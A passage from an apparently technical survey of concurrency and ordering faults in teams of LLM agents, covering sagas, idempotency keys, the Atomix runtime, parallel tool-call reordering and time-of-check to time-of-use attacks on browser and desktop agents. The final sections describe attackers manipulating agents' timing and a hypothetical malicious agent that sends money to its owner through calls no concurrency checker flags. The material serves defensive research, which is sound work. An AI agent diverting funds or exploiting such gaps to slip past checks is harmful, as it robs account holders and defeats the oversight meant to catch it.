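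Sagas give up very little concurrency, because no step holds a lock while the next one runs, but they do give up isolation. Suppose agent A reserves the last room in a hotel, and agent B tells another customer that the hotel is full. If A's saga then fails, it cancels the reservation but doesn't retract B's message. A saga also doesn't prevent an overdraft. If A pays 60 and B pays 70 from a shared account that holds 100, both payments succeed, so no compensation starts.

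SagaLLM, a system published in 2025, applies compensation to teams of LLM agents. Khan took the flight example from its travel-booking workflow and considers compensation one possible response to the wrong booking. But the booking for 14 June succeeded, so no failed step would trigger a cancellation. A separate check would first have to find that the trip had moved to 21 June, and the airline might still charge for the change.

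### Idempotency keys

Before compensating or retrying a step, the software must determine whether the step happened. If a payment request times out, the payment may have gone through before the connection failed. Sending the request again could then duplicate the payment, but if the first payment didn't go through, giving up would leave the bill unpaid.

An *idempotency key* makes the retry safe. The software attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the payment service stores that identifier with the result. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the service returns the stored result without paying again. This guarantees at most one payment per key for as long as the service keeps its record. It barely reduces concurrency, because requests with different keys don't wait for one another.

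A key prevents only repeats of whatever it identifies. If the software creates a random key for each new payment, two agents that both decide to pay invoice 17 will use different keys, and the service will pay twice. A key built from the invoice number would stop the second payment. Neither kind of key prevents a payment that is no longer a good idea. A's and B's payments are for different bills, so they have different keys and can still overdraw the account.

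The language model shouldn't write the key, since a restarted model may write a different one. In Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues' runtime, the key comes from the tool or from an *adapter*, a small program that wraps the tool. Their prototype removes duplicates only within a single process, and they don't promise that an action will take effect exactly once if machines crash.

### Holding a call until earlier work has finished

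Atomix separates the moment when an agent requests an effect from the moment when the effect becomes final. A transaction goes through four stages:

1. Atomix gives the transaction a number, its *epoch*. Later transactions get higher numbers.
2. As the agent works, the adapters record what it reads and what it may change. Reversible effects happen immediately. An email or another irreversible call waits, and the agent receives a reply saying that the call is queued.
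3. After every call has returned, the coordinating software *seals* the transaction, which can then add no more reads or effects.
4. Atomix commits the transaction once no earlier one can still affect the same resources, and then releases the email. If the transaction aborts instead, Atomix discards the email and compensates the reversible effects.

To decide when a transaction can commit, Atomix keeps a number called a *frontier* for each resource r. The coordinating software raises frontier(r) to e only after every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted. A transaction T with epoch e(T) can commit only if

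frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or may change

Suppose agent A, with epoch 4, has to cancel a shop order, and agent B, with epoch 7, has to email the customer a delivery date.

| Event | Frontier of the order | B's email |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the order | 4 | Not yet written |
| B requests the email and finishes | 4 | Waiting |
| A cancels the order and commits | 7 | Waiting |
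| Atomix finds that B's reading is out of date and aborts B | 7 | Discarded |

B then tries again, sees that the order no longer exists, and sends nothing. Without the wait, the customer would have received a delivery date for a cancelled order.

Agents can still reason at the same time, and agents working on different orders don't wait for each other. But B's email can't leave before A finishes, and if A hangs, the email waits until the coordinating software gives up on A. Lyu and colleagues use a broader rule in CoAgent, where a write without an inverse waits for every lower-ranked agent to commit. An agent also can't see a call's result while the call is held back, so if it needs a payment's reference number for its next step, it can't take that step in the same transaction.

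Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether emails were sent from transactions that later aborted. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of abort, such as a failed tool or an outdated reading.

| Method | Emails that escaped, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

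Replaying from a checkpoint sent emails again after failures and timeouts. Atomix's zero follows from its design, since an email held until the commit can't be sent before an abort. The last row shows how much the results depend on the category a developer assigns to each tool. Describing the affected resources too narrowly is also dangerous, and in another test it let through 66 violations in 200 trials.

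Two other methods also let no emails escape. In one, *Try-Confirm-Cancel*, a tool first reserves what it needs and acts only when it receives confirmation. This took about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

Mohammadi and colleagues then combined tool failures with four agents competing for two orders. With failures injected at a rate of 10 percent, 84 percent of runs ended cleanly under Atomix, 82 percent under optimistic control and 81 percent with a lock held for the whole task. The differences between these three results are within the range of chance. Sagas reached 68 percent, compared with 67 percent without any protection, which is consistent with sagas not controlling the order in which agents act.

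Holding calls back doesn't make several irreversible calls atomic. If a transaction includes a payment and an email, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the payment goes out and the email service then fails permanently, the transaction is left half done. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that no software above the tools can prevent this. The payment and email services would have to support a shared commit protocol, which ordinary email servers don't. Atomix can only retry a limited number of times, then stop and record which effects went out.

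### Five calls that finish in the wrong order

Tool-effect reordering, which needs only one agent, can make an irreversible effect come too early. Khan reproduced it with ToolNode, the standard component that runs tool calls in LangGraph. A model may request several calls in one turn, and ToolNode runs them all in parallel. Khan asked models to set up a database-backed service with five tools:

1. `create_database`
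2. `run_migrations`
3. `seed_reference_data`
4. `build_search_index`
5. `enable_live_traffic`

Each step depends on the ones before it. The prompt described the task and the tools but didn't ask the model to run anything in parallel. When a model requested all five calls in one turn, in the right order, the fastest calls took effect first. In one case, live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet.

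| Model | Turns | Turns with several calls | Turns with effects out of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the effects were out of order in all 18 turns that contained all five calls, and in 4 of the 12 turns that contained two calls. Five calls can finish in 120 orders, only one of which is correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this fault because it requested only one call per turn.

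The component and the models' requests were real, but Khan simulated the tools' delays and effects, so 22 out of 30 isn't a failure rate for real deployments. When Khan gave every tool the same delay, no effects occurred out of order, which confirms that differences in speed cause the fault.

The transcript doesn't show the problem, because ToolNode returns results in the order the calls were requested, even if they finished in a different order. In all 33 turns with several calls, the transcript showed the correct order. Neither a developer who reads the transcript nor a checker that takes its order from it will find anything wrong, so the log has to record when each effect happened.

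Khan replaced ToolNode with a *sequencer*, which waits for each call to finish before starting the next. None of the 33 batches then took effect out of order. The sequencer removes all parallelism within a turn, so five calls of one second each take five seconds instead of one. Independent calls could safely overlap, but the software would need a way to identify them. `enable_live_traffic` doesn't use any value that `create_database` returns, so only the tools' declared footprints could reveal that one depends on the other.

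### Changing the state between the check and the action

An attacker can exploit the same gaps that cause accidents. A *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault occurs when something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. In the classic case, a program checks a file's permissions, an attacker swaps in a different file, and the program opens that file instead.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study this fault in LLM agents. They took 66 tasks from a benchmark with simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tools, and judged by hand that 56 of them relied on an earlier reading staying true. They tested three defenses with GPT-4o:

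- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor looked for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own solutions and 14 percent in the agent's plans.
- Combining two calls into one tool shortened the gap between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

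With all three defenses, the share of executed runs containing such a fault fell from 12 to 8 percent. The shorter gap is the clearest improvement, but a combined tool is fully safe only if the service itself performs the check and the action in one atomic step, as `withdraw(n)` does. Otherwise another client can still act during the 0.07-second gap.

Little research has followed. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, places only two papers in this category. In the second, *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents, and every one failed on at least one kind of page change. In one task, an agent must buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks, but $700 by the time it clicks. Agents that identified a button by its place in the page's code usually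 coped with layout changes, but those that clicked on screen coordinates didn't. Neither approach helped when the price changed, because the right button was still there.

Such changes can happen without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which an advertisement loads late on a news site and covers the link the agent meant to click.

Desktop agents have the same gap. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports an average of 6.5 seconds between the screenshot and the resulting action, over ten tasks with Claude Opus 4.6.

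The main defense in both papers is to check again immediately before acting. Jiang and colleagues record changes to the page while the model is planning, and cancel the action if they find any. This shortens the gap between checking and acting from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but they note that software in the browser can't make the two steps atomic. Xu's software compares the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. It stopped all 180 attacks that altered either one, but almost none that changed a web page without changing its appearance.

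Shortening the gap between checking and acting protects better against accidents than against attacks. If another agent changes an item once a minute at a random moment, the change will fall within a 1.7-second gap about 2.8 percent of the time and within a 0.07-second gap about 0.1 percent of the time. An attacker who can make a thousand random attempts still has about a 69 percent chance of hitting the shorter gap at least once, and one who can tell when the agent checks needs far fewer attempts. To close the gap entirely, the ticket seller would have to accept a conditional request, such as "buy if the price is at most $600".

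### Attacks made of ordinary requests

Online shops had this problem before LLM agents existed. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) describes attackers who only send ordinary requests at the same time and need no access to a shop's servers or database. In 2014, the Bitcoin exchange Flexcoin shut down after an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests and overdrew accounts before the exchange updated their balances.

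Warszawski and Bailis examined 12 open-source shop applications and found 22 vulnerabilities in 11 of them. Some let customers overspend gift cards or get goods without paying. About two million websites used these applications, but Warszawski and Bailis tested only their own installations and didn't establish how many live sites were vulnerable.

Five of the vulnerabilities came from databases running at a weak isolation level, so a stronger setting would have prevented them. In the other 17, the application hadn't put the check and the write in the same transaction. Even a fully serializable database can't prevent these, because it treats the check and the write as separate transactions. In Magento, for example, developers had locked the stock record before changing it, but the application read the stock level before the transaction began.

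Agents have the same fault if `get_balance` and `pay(n)` each run in their own transaction, because no isolation level covers the reasoning in between.

The shops that avoided particular attacks did so in several ways, and a tool's developer can use the same ones:

- Locking a record when reading it keeps it unchanged until the transaction ends.
- Reading a shopping cart only once, and working out both the price and the list of goods from that reading, prevents the two from disagreeing.
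- Checking the rule again near the end catches changes made in between. Spree, the only application without a vulnerability, checked a voucher's limit three times during checkout.

These faults rarely appear in normal use, because few requests overlap. Warszawski and Bailis therefore logged requests, which could run one at a time, and built a graph of every way they could repeat and overlap. A cycle in the graph indicates a possible anomaly. The median application had 726 suspicious pairs of operations, or 37 after the researchers restricted the search to data that mattered, such as voucher use. The approach suits web applications better than agents, because a web application's code is fixed, while an agent may make calls that its old logs don't contain. Chen, Kwon and Lee write in *RACEDB* that automated detectors often fall short even for web applications, because application logic and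 database access interact in complicated ways.

### Guarantees against a hostile schedule

An attacker who chooses the timing can keep creating the rare order of actions that causes a failure, so failures can be more frequent than the rate measured under ordinary conditions. A guarantee about every run still holds during such an attack, because it includes the runs whose timing the attacker chooses.

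| Protection | Effect of an attacker choosing the timing |
|---|---|
| `withdraw(n)` refuses overdrafts | Still holds, in any order |
| Serializable transactions | Still hold, for reads and writes inside the transaction |
| Atomix's hold on emails | Still holds, if every call goes through a correct adapter |
| A coordination protocol that passed model checking | Still holds, if the agents follow it |
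| CoAgent's notifications | Still arrive, but the attacker can choose changes that agents tend to misjudge |
| Another check just before acting | Fails if the change comes after the check |
| A measured or learned failure rate | No longer applies |

The first four rows describe safety properties, which don't ensure that the work gets done. Under optimistic control, an attacker who can write to an item that an agent has read can make the agent abort repeatedly. Each write takes the attacker milliseconds and wastes at least one of the agent's generations. Locks prevent this, but an attacker who obtains a lock can make everyone else wait. Jiang and colleagues' page monitor has a similar weakness, because a page that keeps changing can stop the agent from acting at all.

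### A malicious agent with well-ordered writes

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent teams, distinguishes attackers who supply outside content, act as users, control a member agent, or control shared components such as the coordinator. An attacker who controls a shared component can break the assumptions behind many of the guarantees, for example by falsely reporting to Atomix that earlier work has finished.

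A malicious agent can do harm without violating any concurrency property. Suppose agent M has permission to use `withdraw(n)`. It waits until no other agent is active, reads the balance of 100, and sends 60 to its owner. The calls are linearizable, the history is serializable, there are no races or stale reads, and M follows the locking protocol. No concurrency checker will report anything, because the same calls in the same order could be a legitimate payment. Khan excludes malicious agents for this reason and treats defending against them as a separate problem.

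The rule inside `withdraw(n)` still prevents M from taking more than the account holds. A developer can add other rules there, such as a list of approved recipients or a limit for each agent. Mohammadi and colleagues also recommend giving agents only the permissions they need, keeping audit logs, and checking irreversible actions against a policy. Such a check can prevent the theft only if it runs before the money leaves. Atomix can run a check supplied by the developer just before it commits a transaction, while the payment is still waiting, but it doesn't guarantee that the check will detect a theft.
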